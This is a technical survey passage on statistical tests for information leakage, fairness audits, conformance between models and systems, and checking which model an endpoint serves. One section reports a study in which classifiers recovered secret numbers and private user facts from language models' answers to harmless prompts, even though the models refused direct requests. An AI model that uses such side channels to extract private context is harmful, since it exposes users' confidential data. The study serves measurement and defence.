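Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also derive a test for zero leakage. If nothing leaks, 2n · ln 2 times the uncorrected estimate approximately follows a χ² distribution with (I − 1)(J − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example, this puts the 95% limit at 0.077 bits. But the approximation is poor with only five runs per secret–output pair. The exact average of the estimate is also about 0.077 bits, so the test would raise a false alarm about half the time instead of 5% of the time. They advise using far more runs than there are pairs, and with 100,000 runs the false alarm rate would be close to 5%.

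Shuffling avoids the approximation. The tester randomly reassigns the secrets to the recorded outputs, which breaks any real connection between them, and recomputes the estimate. Repeating this many times shows how large the estimate gets by chance. The leakiEst library, by Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, also compares its estimate with a simulated "no leakage" distribution.

Estimates of min-entropy leakage have a larger bias. In the same example, guessing the more frequent secret for each output appears to be right 62% of the time, which gives an estimated leak of 0.32 bits. This excess shrinks only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n for mutual information. One remedy is to choose the guesses using some of the runs and measure their success rate on the rest. No guessing rule has a true success rate above V(X|Y), so this estimate tends to be too low instead of too high.

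Counting how often each output occurs with each secret does not work when outputs almost never repeat, as with long texts. Nearly every text in the sample then occurs with only one secret, so the uncorrected estimate of mutual information is close to the full entropy of the secret, whether or not the system leaks.

### Estimators and their results

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues tested Mixminion, a remailer that shuffles e-mails to hide who is writing to whom. The secret was the order in which three messages arrived. From 1,000 runs, they estimated a capacity of 0.023 bits between the order of arrival and the order of departure, which is below 0.0355, their 95% limit for zero leakage. They then made 10,000 runs over three weeks and also recorded the size and number of packets, which gave 436 different outputs. Noise alone contributes about 0.16 bits here, according to the bias formula. The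 corrected estimate was 0.025 bits, with an interval from 0 to 0.041, so the data show no evidence of a leak but do not rule out a small one.

*LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) automated the procedure for Java programs. The tester marks the secret and observable values in the source code. LeakWatch then runs the program until it has at least four runs per secret–output pair and the corrected estimate stops changing. It reloads the program's classes for each run so that stored values don't carry over and make the runs dependent.

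In one example program, four dining cryptographers exchange messages. The payer first sends payment details to the waiter and so tends to announce late. The order of the announcements therefore leaks information about who paid, even though their content does not identify the payer. A test that checks only the content would miss this leak.

LeakWatch estimated the mutual information at 1.15 of a possible 2 bits after 2,600 runs, and the min-entropy leakage at 0.47 bits after 6,080 runs. These estimates cannot both be right for the same system. A maximum of 2 bits means that the four diners are equally likely to pay. The mutual information estimate leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty, so the best guess of who paid must be right at least 2^−0.85 = 55% of the time, but a min-entropy leakage of 0.47 bits corresponds to only 35%. The timing may have changed between the two measurements.

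Chothia and colleagues then made each diner wait 100 milliseconds before announcing. After 5,700 runs of the changed program, LeakWatch found no leak.

Biondi and colleagues' tool HyLeak requires a program's source code and combines exact analysis with sampling. It splits the program into components, such as the branches of an "if" statement, and estimates whether exact analysis or sampling would take less computation for each one. If a component's output doesn't depend on the secret, HyLeak samples it with one secret and reuses the result for the others. It then adds up the components' joint distributions and computes the leakage from the total. Unlike the leakage, the bias and variance of the estimate are sums over the components, so HyLeak can give more runs to the components that contribute the most error.

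The next table compares the methods on three of their benchmarks, with 50,000 runs for the methods that sample.

| Program | True leakage (bits) | Exact analysis | Sampling only: time, error | HyLeak: time, error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk, largest version | 2.07 | 122 s | 6.1 s, 0.046 | 5.3 s, 0.0003 |
| Cryptographers at three tables, one of them lying | 0.503 | 397 s | 106 s, 0.0002 | 79 s, 0.000001 |
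| Smart grid, five households' consumption secret | 0.587 | 136 s | 21 s, 0.623 | 16 s, 0.295 |

HyLeak was the fastest and more accurate than sampling alone on all three programs, but it still overstated the smart grid's leakage by half. On the second program, Biondi and colleagues report that LeakWatch's own method gives 0.362 bits instead of 0.503. They trace the error to LeakWatch's bias correction, which fails when some secrets cannot produce some outputs.

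F-BLEAU handles large output spaces by treating leakage estimation as a classification problem. A classifier that predicts the secret from the output is an attacker with one guess, and its error rate cannot be lower than the Bayes risk, 1 − V(X|Y). Counting is equivalent to using a classifier that can only guess blindly on an output it hasn't seen. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead predicts the secret that produced the most similar known output. If the number of outputs is finite, the error rates of both converge to the Bayes risk as the number of runs grows. A variant that takes a vote among several neighbours also works for continuous outputs such as running times.

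Cherubin and colleagues measured how many runs each method needs to come close to the true Bayes risk.

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Vote among neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| The same with more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| "Spiky": adjacent outputs come from different secrets | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

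The advantage depends on similar outputs coming from the same secret. Cherubin and colleagues built the Spiky system as a counterexample, in which similar outputs lead the classifier to guess the wrong secret. No method is fastest on every system, so F-BLEAU runs several and selects the one that converges fastest. It does not provide confidence intervals.

In a test on location data with artificial noise, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. leakiEst, which uses counts, estimated 2.59 bits, and F-BLEAU, which scores its classifiers on separate runs, estimated 1.86 bits. Both errors are in the directions expected from the bias argument.

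Cherubin and colleagues also analysed the response times of chips in European passports to see whether two responses could be identified as coming from the same passport. In two of the four data sets, leakiEst found no evidence of a leak, but F-BLEAU's classifier was right 51% and 54% of the time. They conclude that a working attack exists in both cases. But with about 1,000 examples per data set, the standard error is at least 1.6 percentage points, so a 51% success rate is indistinguishable from guessing.

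### Secrets in a language model's context

A language model that works as a personal assistant may have private data in its context, the text it receives along with a request. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such data affects answers to unrelated requests. They gave eight proprietary models a random number and told them to keep it secret. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the number from a model's answers to harmless prompts, much as F-BLEAU does, and tested them on secrets not used in training.

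A random two-digit number has an entropy of 6.64 bits. Given the models' answers, the lowest uncertainty any classifier achieved was 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A classifier's uncertainty is on average at least as large as the true H(X|Y), so the models leaked at least about 4.6 and 6.1 bits. The true figures are probably higher, because for both models some classifier identified every test number correctly. If the number can always be recovered, no uncertainty remains, and the 2.06 bits reflect badly calibrated probabilities. However, these are the best results over 18 prompt templates and several classifiers, and selecting the best results tends to overstate the attacker's success.

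With four digits, the classifiers recovered the whole number in 82% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% by chance. They did no better than chance at that length for two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a study of seven models, found that showing a model's reasoning or its token probabilities adds about 0.5 bits of leakage per query.

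Privacy tests for language models usually rely on a judge that reads each answer and looks for the secret. Fairoze and colleagues compared such a judge with a trained classifier on 15 facts about users, such as health conditions, using routine answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier's rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 0.319, and the judge's by 0.058. If each fact is true of half the users, the classifier is right 66% of the time and the judge 53%. The judge evaluates one answer at a time, so it can't detect a secret that only changes how often certain answers occur.

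## Checking the fairness of stochastic classifiers and policies

Many fairness requirements have the same form as noninterference. A sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity takes the place of the secret, and a decision about a person takes the place of the public output. (The fairness that Wang and colleagues express in HyperPSTL is a different matter, since it concerns the workload of servers.)

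### Fairness definitions as hyperproperties

Suppose each run of a hiring system draws a random applicant and then decides whether to hire them. Demographic parity requires two groups to have similar hiring rates. Under the "80% rule", a legal guideline on hiring discrimination, the minority's rate must be at least 80% of the majority's. In HyperPCTL*, with min and maj as labels for the applicant's group, this is

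P^π₁(F (hire_π₁ ∧ min_π₁)) / P^π₂(F min_π₂) ≥ 0.8 · P^π₃(F (hire_π₃ ∧ maj_π₃)) / P^π₄(F maj_π₄)

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among qualified applicants, so each of the four probabilities also includes the label "qualified". Both requirements compare two conditional probabilities without matching one run with another, so an auditor can estimate each rate separately, and one decision per applicant is enough even if the classifier decides at random. In QHL, Ahmadian and Torfah's conditional quantifiers can express each rate as an average over the runs from one group.

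Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions, so it relates pairs of runs. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, write it as

P(same decision | similar applicants) > 1 − ε

and note that self-composition can encode it. The formula suits deterministic programs. For a stochastic classifier, it is too strict in the same way as observational determinism, since even a lottery that gives everyone a 50% chance of a job violates it. It is better to compare probabilities, as in the HyperPCTL formula

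∀σ. ∀σ′. similar(σ, σ′) ⇒ P(F hire_σ) − P(F hire_σ′) ≤ ε

where each state stands for an applicant. Sampling cannot cover every pair if there are many possible applicants, but it can estimate the average squared gap over similar pairs. The tester runs the classifier twice on both applicants, takes the difference between their results in each round, and multiplies the two differences. The expected product is the squared gap between their hiring probabilities. If its average over all similar pairs is at most 0.0001, at most 1% of these pairs have a gap of 0.1 or more.

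Counterfactual fairness compares the decision an applicant receives with the one the same person would have received with a different sensitive attribute. Comparing group rates can miss violations. For example, a program might hire men with odd application numbers and women with even ones. It would hire half of each group, but changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

Nobody can observe the counterfactual applicant, so the comparison needs a causal model. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) check a variant called path-specific causal fairness, in which sex may affect the decision only through a chosen factor, such as a college degree. They sample each woman's degree as if she were a man and then compare the average hiring rates of women and men. This again compares two probabilities, so the program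 with odd and even numbers would pass.

### How precisely an audit must know the rates

Suppose an audit measures hiring rates of 0.30 for the minority and 0.36 for the majority. The ratio is 0.83, above the required 0.8, but both rates are estimates. The next table shows what the true ratio could be. The sample sizes come from Hoeffding's bound, with a total error probability of 0.05 split equally between the two rates.

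| Error in each rate | Possible ratios | Applicants per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.74 to 0.94 | 5,500 |
| 0.0067 | 0.80 to 0.87 | 49,300 |
| 0.005 | 0.81 to 0.86 | 87,600 |

With an error of 0.02, the audit settles nothing. The error has to fall to 0.0067 before the whole range is above 0.8.

The auditor needs fewer samples if they avoid the division. The 80% rule is equivalent to P_min − 0.8 · P_maj ≥ 0, and the measured left-hand side is 0.30 − 0.288 = 0.012. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to this difference reduces the requirement to about 21,000 applicants per group.

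### VeriFair

An auditor doesn't know in advance how close the ratio will be to 0.8, and so cannot know which sample size will be enough. Bastani and colleagues' tool VeriFair keeps sampling until it can decide. For demographic parity, it works as follows:

1. Draw an applicant from each group and run the classifier on both.
2. Update the two estimated rates and their error e. After n applicants per group, e = √((0.6 · ln L + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n), where L = 1 + ln n / ln 1.1 and δ is half the total error probability.
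3. Carry the errors through the formula. If an estimate E has error e, then 1/E has error e/(E(E − e)). The product of E and E′ has error E·e′ + E′·e + e·e′. The error probabilities of the two rates add up.
4. Report "fair" if the estimated ratio minus its error is at least 0.8, and "unfair" if the ratio plus its error is below 0.8. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The bound in step 2 is an adaptive concentration inequality, which remains valid no matter when the tool stops sampling. In the example, if the measured rates stay at 0.30 and 0.36, VeriFair stops after about 163,000 applicants per group. At that point, the error bounds are 0.0064 for each rate, 0.050 for the inverse of the majority's rate, and 0.033 for the ratio, which is just small enough to separate 0.833 from 0.8. An auditor who knew the right sample size beforehand would have needed less than a third as many applicants.

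Lowering the total error probability from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁰ takes comparatively few extra samples, increasing the number only to about 433,000. VeriFair has no indifference region, so it will probably never stop if the true ratio is exactly 0.8.

### FairSquare's exact integration

FairSquare, a tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, computes the rates from the program's code instead of sampling. It needs a population model, a small random program that generates applicants. In an example that Bastani and colleagues adapted from FairSquare, the rank of an applicant's college is normally distributed with mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Years of experience have mean 15 for men and 10 for women, with standard deviation 5. The classifier hires anyone whose college ranks in the top 5 or who has more than 5 years of experience.

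If we plot rank against experience, the hired applicants fill two rectangles. One contains everyone with a rank of at most 5, and the other everyone with a rank above 5 and more than 5 years of experience. The probability of each rectangle is the product of two one-dimensional probabilities, so the probability of being hired is 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.977 = 0.978 for men and 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.841 = 0.845 for women. The ratio is 0.86, so the program satisfies the 80% rule.

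For most programs, the region can't be divided into a finite set of rectangles. For example, if the classifier compares experience with rank, the region has a diagonal boundary. FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find one rectangle after another inside the region, without overlaps. Their total probability is a lower bound on the hiring rate, and rectangles outside the region give an upper bound. The tool stops when the bounds are tight enough to show whether the ratio meets the threshold, and its verdict has no error probability. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023), a later paper by other researchers, estimates the ratio itself, but without statistical guarantees on the relative error.

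Albarghouthi and colleagues trained decision trees, support vector machines and very small neural networks to predict whether a person has a high income. They combined 13 classifiers with three population models and asked whether women's rate of "high" predictions was more than 85% of men's. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair.

In Bastani and colleagues' comparison on this benchmark, FairSquare solved 35 of the 39 problems within a limit of 900 seconds each. VeriFair solved all 39 in at most 190 seconds each, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and was faster on 30. Their answers matched wherever both tools gave one. FairSquare was faster mostly on simple problems, where a few rectangles are enough.

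VeriFair only needs to run the classifier, so it also works on large networks. Bastani and colleagues used it to test a network that recognizes sketches of dogs, with two generative networks producing sketches in the style of people from the United States and from other countries. Together the networks had 16 million parameters. VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches to find the classifier unfair. The classifier recognized dogs in sketches in the foreign style at only about 59% of the rate for the American style, far below the required 85%. When the required ratio was lowered to 60%, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 59% it had no result after 96 hours. The comparison also depends on the generators, because the classifier will look unfair to a group if that group's generator draws dogs worse than real people do.

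### Choices that sampling cannot settle

The same classifier can be fair for one population and unfair for another. Seven of the 13 income classifiers passed when the population model treated all features as independent, but failed under both models that included correlations. None of the decision trees uses the applicant's sex, but other features are correlated with it. In the hiring example, lowering women's average experience from 10 years to 8 reduces the ratio from 0.86 to 0.75, so the unchanged program violates the 80% rule. A test's error probability doesn't account for an inaccurate population model, because the test assumes the model is correct.

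More samples won't settle which definition of fairness to use either. Suppose half of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and a program hires exactly the qualified applicants. The program satisfies equal opportunity, but it hires the second group at 0.6 times the rate of the first, so it fails demographic parity under the 80% rule.

One of the income classifiers shows a similar conflict. Albarghouthi and colleagues modified a decision tree as a simple form of affirmative action, giving women a 15% chance of having a "low" decision reversed. The modified tree passed under all three population models, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. But a man with the same record as one of these women has no chance of a reversal, which violates individual fairness with a tolerance below 0.15 if the definition counts the two as similar.

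Checking equal opportunity also requires data that may not exist. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so its records do not show how many of the rejected applicants were creditworthy.

### Monitoring during deployment

A monitor uses one long sequence of real decisions instead of drawing test applicants. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) models the sequence as a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities. The monitor records which state follows each visit to a state, and after every observation it reports an interval for the chosen fairness measure. Each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's experiments.

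The paper combines the group's earlier monitors, which are pointwise sound, with new ones that are uniformly sound. A pointwise guarantee covers only a single check at a time fixed in advance. The new monitors' intervals form a confidence sequence, so their guarantee covers all times at once. An operator who suspends a system at the first alarm needs this stronger guarantee.

The task is much harder if the monitor cannot observe the whole state, for example if it observes an applicant's group but not their credit score. The monitor then needs an upper bound on the mixing time, the number of steps the chain takes to get close to its long-run behaviour. If this bound is 10 steps, the paper's formula requires about 266,000 observations to estimate how often "applicant from group A" is followed by "loan granted" to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For independent draws, Hoeffding's bound requires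 738 observations.

Monitoring a single run can reveal a bias that disappears when many runs are averaged. Suppose a bank tosses a coin on its first day to choose between a policy that favours group A and one that favours group B by the same amount, then keeps that policy forever. The two groups do equally well on average over fresh runs, so a statistical model checker that compares their average rates would accept the bank, even though every run is biased. Henzinger and colleagues make this point with two biased coins, and therefore define fairness by the long-run frequencies of the observed run.

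### Audits by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, treat an audit as a game. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that two groups have different acceptance rates. Before each pair of decisions Y₀ and Y₁, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. The pair then multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

If the rates are equal, this factor is 1 on average, whatever the auditor's stake. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. She can therefore check after every pair and report unfairness as soon as her wealth reaches 20, with a false alarm probability of at most 5%.

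With acceptance rates of 0.36 and 0.30, the best constant stake is 0.135. Her wealth grows by 13.5% when only the majority applicant succeeds, shrinks by 13.5% when only the minority applicant does, and otherwise stays the same. It reaches 20 after about 740 pairs, which refutes exact equality, but the same rates satisfy the 80% rule. To collect evidence that the rule holds, the auditor can use the factor 1 + λ(Y_min − 0.8 · Y_maj) with a positive stake λ. This factor is at most 1 on average if the system violates the rule. With the best stake, her wealth reaches 20 after about 15,000 pairs. A real auditor has to learn a good stake from earlier pairs and will usually need more.

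Chugg and colleagues also give a version that allows a tolerance ε. It runs two games simultaneously, with the factors 1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀ − ε). As printed, this version is flawed because it permits negative stakes. If the rates are equal, both expressions in brackets average −ε, so a sceptic who learns to bet negatively accumulates wealth even though the system is fair. With ε = 0.1 and both rates at 0.5, this would cause a false alarm after roughly 370 pairs. Restricting λ to values from 0 to 1/(1 + ε) fixes the flaw.

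In experiments on credit, census and health insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting for exact equality with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels. Repeating a permutation test on each new batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the error limit for each successive batch made the permutation tests slower than betting. Betting also works when the model or the population changes, as long as the groups' rates remain equal to each other, and it can reweight data from an unrepresentative sample. But it may miss a gap that opens and later closes.

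*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies auditors who can query a deployed classifier but may see only part of its output. The paper's sequential tests use likelihoods and a tolerance. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions can still test demographic parity and equal opportunity. The experiments draw from a fixed pool of held-out cases, so a verdict applies to new applicants only to the extent that the pool resembles them.

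### Policies that change the population

A lending policy can be fair in each decision and still widen the gap between groups. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that lends to eligible people from two groups at equal rates. If borrowers in the poorer group default more often, their credit scores fall, which lowers the group's average. The bank satisfies equal opportunity throughout, so a monitor for that requirement would not detect the widening gap.

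Their monitor instead tracks the current difference between the groups' average credit scores. Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws does not apply, because the population has changed since the old observations and each new observation depends on earlier decisions. The method assumes a known "change function" that gives the effect of each event on the group's average. For example, in a group of N people, a repayment might raise the average by 1/N points and a default might lower it by the same amount. An old score plus all later changes is an unbiased estimate of the current average. The errors then form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has mean zero given everything before it, and concentration inequalities for such sequences give the interval.

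The corrections depend on the change function being right. If a default lowers a person's score by two points instead of the assumed one, then in a group of 1,000 people the corrections understate the fall in the average score by 0.1 points for every 100 defaults.

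## Testing whether a system conforms to its model

A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the two behave alike, which engineers call conformance. Conformance matters to anyone who verifies a simplified simulation, replaces a slow controller with a fast one, or uses a language model that another company hosts. Engineers can also compare one system's behavior under two conditions. Volkswagen's emission-control software, for example, behaved differently in laboratory tests than on the road.

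### Model and system side by side

HyperPCTL quantifies over the states of a single Markov chain, so the first step is to combine the two systems into one. We take the states of both, add no transitions between them, and label the model's starting state mod and the real system's starting state sys. For events e₁, …, eₖ and a tolerance ε, conformance is

∀σ. ∀σ′. (mod_σ ∧ sys_σ′) ⇒ ⋀ᵢ |P(F eᵢ_σ) − P(F eᵢ_σ′)| ≤ ε

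where each absolute value abbreviates two inequalities. The formula has the same form as noninterference, with "model or system" in place of the secret.

Both quantifiers in the conformance formula must be "for all". Ábrahám and colleagues print the second as ∃σ′ in both their MDP paper and their parameter synthesis paper. That version is true of any two systems, because choosing a σ′ that is not a starting state makes the condition before the arrow false. Their synthesis experiment must have used the intended meaning, since it rejected all parameter values but one.

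A system and its model can have the same probabilities for a few events and different probabilities for others. Suppose that in the model, a car meets an obstacle in 10% of runs and brakes in exactly those runs. The real car also meets an obstacle in 10% of runs and brakes in 10%, but the probability that it does both in the same run is zero, compared with 10% in the model.

| Event | Model | Real car |
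| --- | --- | --- |
| An obstacle appears | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The car brakes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An obstacle appears and the car does not brake | 0 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one of "obstacle" and "brakes" happens | 0 | 0.2 |

On the top two events, the car conforms perfectly. It also hits every obstacle.

### Closeness of distributions and of paired runs

A stricter requirement limits the gap for every event, including unlisted ones. The largest gap, half the ℓ₁ distance, is 0.2 in the car example. If the largest gap is at most ε, every probability proved for the model holds for the system to within ε. But testing this requirement for long runs takes far too many samples, as the bounds for closeness testing show.

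In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) propose a different requirement, based on how far apart the two systems' runs are when both receive the same input. Two small examples, adapted from theirs, show that having close distributions is not the same as having close runs.

| Two systems | Largest gap for any event | Distance between paired outputs |
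| --- | --- | --- |
| One always outputs 0, the other always 0.01 | 1 | Always 0.01 |
| Both output a random number from 0 to 100, independently | 0 | At most 1 in only 2% of pairs |

The bottom row also shows that a system may fail to conform to an exact copy of itself. A specification for paired runs therefore has to state what the two runs share, which could be the starting position, the outside disturbances or every random number. A combined model draws the shared part once and passes it to both copies.

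### One test for every time limit

In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2020) compare the probabilities of infinitely many events at once. A typical family of events is "the system reaches its target range within time t", for every t. As a function of t, the probability of this event is the cumulative distribution of the arrival time. Conformance requires the two systems' distributions to differ by less than ε at every t.

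The classic Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest distance between two such curves, but only to test whether they are identical. Wang and colleagues add a tolerance:

1. Run both systems and record the arrival times.
2. Compute g, the largest distance between the two observed curves.
3. With n and m runs so far, compute 2·exp(−2(g − ε)²·nm/(n + m)). If this is below the error limit, report "conforms" for g < ε and "does not conform" for g > ε. Otherwise, return to step 1.

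They tested tolerances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, each with error limits of 0.05 and 0.01.

| Comparison | Observed g | Result | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toyota engine: detailed and simplified model, time to reach the target air–fuel ratio | 1.00 | Fails at every tolerance | 8–39 |
| Power grid: detailed and averaged model, largest voltage deviation | 0.94–1.00 | Fails at every tolerance | 8–39 |
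| Lane keeping: conventional controller and network with 30 neurons per layer, settling time | 0.98–1.00 | Fails at every tolerance | 8–43 |
| The same with 45 neurons per layer | 0.35–0.42 | Holds only at 0.40 | 73–10,000 |

The simplified engine model usually reaches its target range much sooner than the detailed one, so a guarantee about the simplified model's start-up time does not carry over to the detailed model. A few dozen runs were enough to show this, although the designers had presented the simplified model as representative.

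For lane keeping, Wang and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large network can replace the conventional controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step. The evidence for this is weak. A gap of 0.36 could mean that, by some time limit, one controller has settled in 90% of runs and the other in only 54%. Larger networks did not clearly do better. From 200 runs each, Wang and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.31 with 60 neurons per layer and 0.35 with 300. They attribute the difference to overfitting, but each estimate can be off by about 0.14.

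The test also repeats a flaw in the group's earlier method for HyperPSTL by applying, after every batch, a bound meant for a fixed sample size. This hardly matters when g is near 1 but matters more for the one positive verdict, where g and ε differ by only 0.04.

### Transferring guarantees through paired runs

Qin and colleagues object that two systems can match on arrival times and still behave completely differently. They define two systems as conforming with radius r and failure probability δ if the two runs stay within r of each other throughout in at least a fraction 1 − δ of pairs.

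This lets many guarantees carry over from the model to the system, weakened by a known amount. For example, suppose an aircraft must stay above an altitude of 1,000, and define its margin as its lowest altitude minus 1,000. If two runs are never more than r apart, their margins differ by at most r. If the model's margin is at least c in 95% of runs, and 95% of pairs are within r, then the real aircraft's margin is at least c − r in at least 90% of runs, because the two kinds of exception together make up at most 10%.

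Qin and colleagues estimate r by conformal prediction. They sort the distances of k sampled pairs and take the distance in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, this is the 951st smallest. The distance of a new pair is then at most this estimate with probability at least 95%, but only on average over all the samples the tester might have drawn. With 50 pairs, the estimate covers less than 95% of all pairs about 28% of the time, so the method does not prove conformance, as the paper's theorem states. The largest of 59 distances covers at least 95% of all pairs with 95% confidence.

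The radii in the case studies are too large to be of much use. One study compares two controllers for a simple model of a car, using 3,000 pairs. The first controller has a margin of at least 0.30 in 95% of runs, and r is 0.71, so the guaranteed margin for the second is −0.41. This permits violations, although the second controller's measured margin was 0.11. For an F-16 with altered controller settings, r is 200. The paper also gives a version of the theorem for averages over the worst runs, and in all four case studies the resulting bound permits violations.

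An attacker may choose the input, so Qin and colleagues also define conformance for the worst input. Their algorithm estimates a radius at each point of a grid of inputs, takes the largest, and adds an allowance for inputs between the points. Their proof wrongly assumes that a radius that covers 95% of pairs for each input separately also covers all inputs at once in 95% of cases. With 25 grid points and independent failures, at least one point would fail in up to 72% of cases.

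### Adjusting a model until it conforms

When a model does not conform, an engineer can leave some of its transition probabilities open and solve for values that make it conform. Ábrahám and colleagues do this for HyperPCTL formulas without nested probabilities:

1. Eliminate the states one by one, which turns each probability in the formula into a ratio of polynomials in the unknowns.
2. Ask an SMT solver whether a given range of values contains a solution, and whether it contains a violation.
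3. If it contains both, split the range and repeat, up to a fixed number of pieces.

In their example, the specification is a die that is rolled again after every six, and the implementation imitates it with coin tosses. Both use the same unknown bias p after a six. The tool took 28 seconds to find that the two conform only for p = 0.5.

This answer makes sense if the die and the coins are biased in opposite directions. Suppose that after a six, the die shows 1, 2 and 3 with probability (1 − p)/3 each and the other numbers with probability p/3 each, while the coin version swaps these two probabilities. The probability of ending on 1 is then (1/6)(1 + (1 − p)/(3 − p)) for the die and (1/6)(1 + p/(2 + p)) for the coins. These are equal only if p = 0.5, and all five final numbers then have probability 1/5.

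Exact equality allows only one value of p here, so the tool can never find a range of values that all conform. With a tolerance of 0.01, any p from about 0.44 to 0.56 would conform. A tolerance is also more realistic, since no physical coin has a bias of exactly 0.5.

Gerlach and colleagues extend their analysis of biased coins to dice and ask whether some choice of biases makes the six faces of a simulated die about equally likely. If the permitted interval for the biases excludes 0.5, there may be no such choice. In their test, one protocol needed a tolerance of at least 0.13 and another at least 0.15, which is nearly as large as 1/6, the probability of each face of a fair die.

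If the open choices are a controller's actions, the problem is to find a scheduler. The method in *Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Andriushchenko, Bartocci and colleagues, 2023) can also require a controller to act the same way in states it cannot distinguish. Whatever the method, fitting a model ensures conformance only on the events used in the fit, so an engineer should test other events on fresh runs.

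### Which model an endpoint serves

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model. Many companies host these models and sell access through an endpoint, an address that accepts prompts and returns completions. The host may have compressed the weights to save money or added a watermark, but users see only the completions. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat detecting such changes as a comparison of two distributions of completions, one from the endpoint and one from the published reference weights.

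Their test scores the similarity k of two completions of the same prompt. It then estimates

M = E[k(two from the reference)] + E[k(two from the endpoint)] − 2·E[k(one from each)]

If k is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, M is the squared ℓ₂ distance between the two distributions. A test based on this distance has little power here because long completions almost never repeat. Gao and colleagues instead let k count the positions at which the two texts have the same token or character. This makes M the sum over all positions of the squared ℓ₂ distance between the two distributions at that position. A permutation test can show whether an estimate of M is larger than chance would produce.

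The test gains power but misses some differences. Suppose the reference model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the endpoint answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each position is "yes" half the time in both cases, so M is 0, although the two never give the same pair of answers. For the same reason, M does not detect the car that brakes at the wrong moments.

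In simulations with 25 prompts, ten 50-token completions per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also detect additional training on 1,000 examples of code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit reference weights. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

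One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the reference weights as that Llama model was from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A flagged endpoint does not necessarily give worse answers, though. On programming tasks, M explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Passing does not prove equality, and hosts can change what they serve after the audit.

Later tests get more information from each completion. *DiFR* (2025) describes the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. The test uses one completion per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. It scores each completion by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the endpoint serves the reference model, the score of its completion is equally likely to fall at any position among the local scores. Because the test queries the endpoint only once per prompt,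 an auditor can cover many more prompts with the same number of queries. However, the auditor needs the reference model's token probabilities, whereas the test by Gao and colleagues needs only text.

*DiFR* compares paired runs. The endpoint and the verifier use the same random seed, so identical models should draw the same tokens, except where small numerical differences change a draw.

Suppose the reference model assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the endpoint assigns it 0.6. With independent draws and an error limit of 5%, a sequential test needs about 150 draws on average to reject the reference probability of 0.5. With shared random numbers, the model and the endpoint can disagree in 10% of draws, so the first mismatch takes ten draws on average. The verifier must still allow for mismatches from rounding, and the method works only if the host agrees to synchronize seeds.

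## Two meanings of consistency for language models and agents

Saying that a language model "answers two prompts consistently" can mean that a run from one prompt usually gives the same answer as a run from the other, or that each answer has the same probability under both prompts. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### The two readings as formulas

Take two wordings of a yes-or-no question as starting states of one Markov chain, with the labels A and B. Each run ends in a final state with the label "done", which also has the label "yes" if that is the answer. In HyperPCTL, a pair agreement of at least 0.8 is

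∀σ. ∀σ′. (A_σ ∧ B_σ′) ⇒ P(F (done_σ ∧ done_σ′ ∧ (yes_σ ↔ yes_σ′))) ≥ 0.8

The shorter run waits in its final state for the longer one. Distributional equality with tolerance ε is

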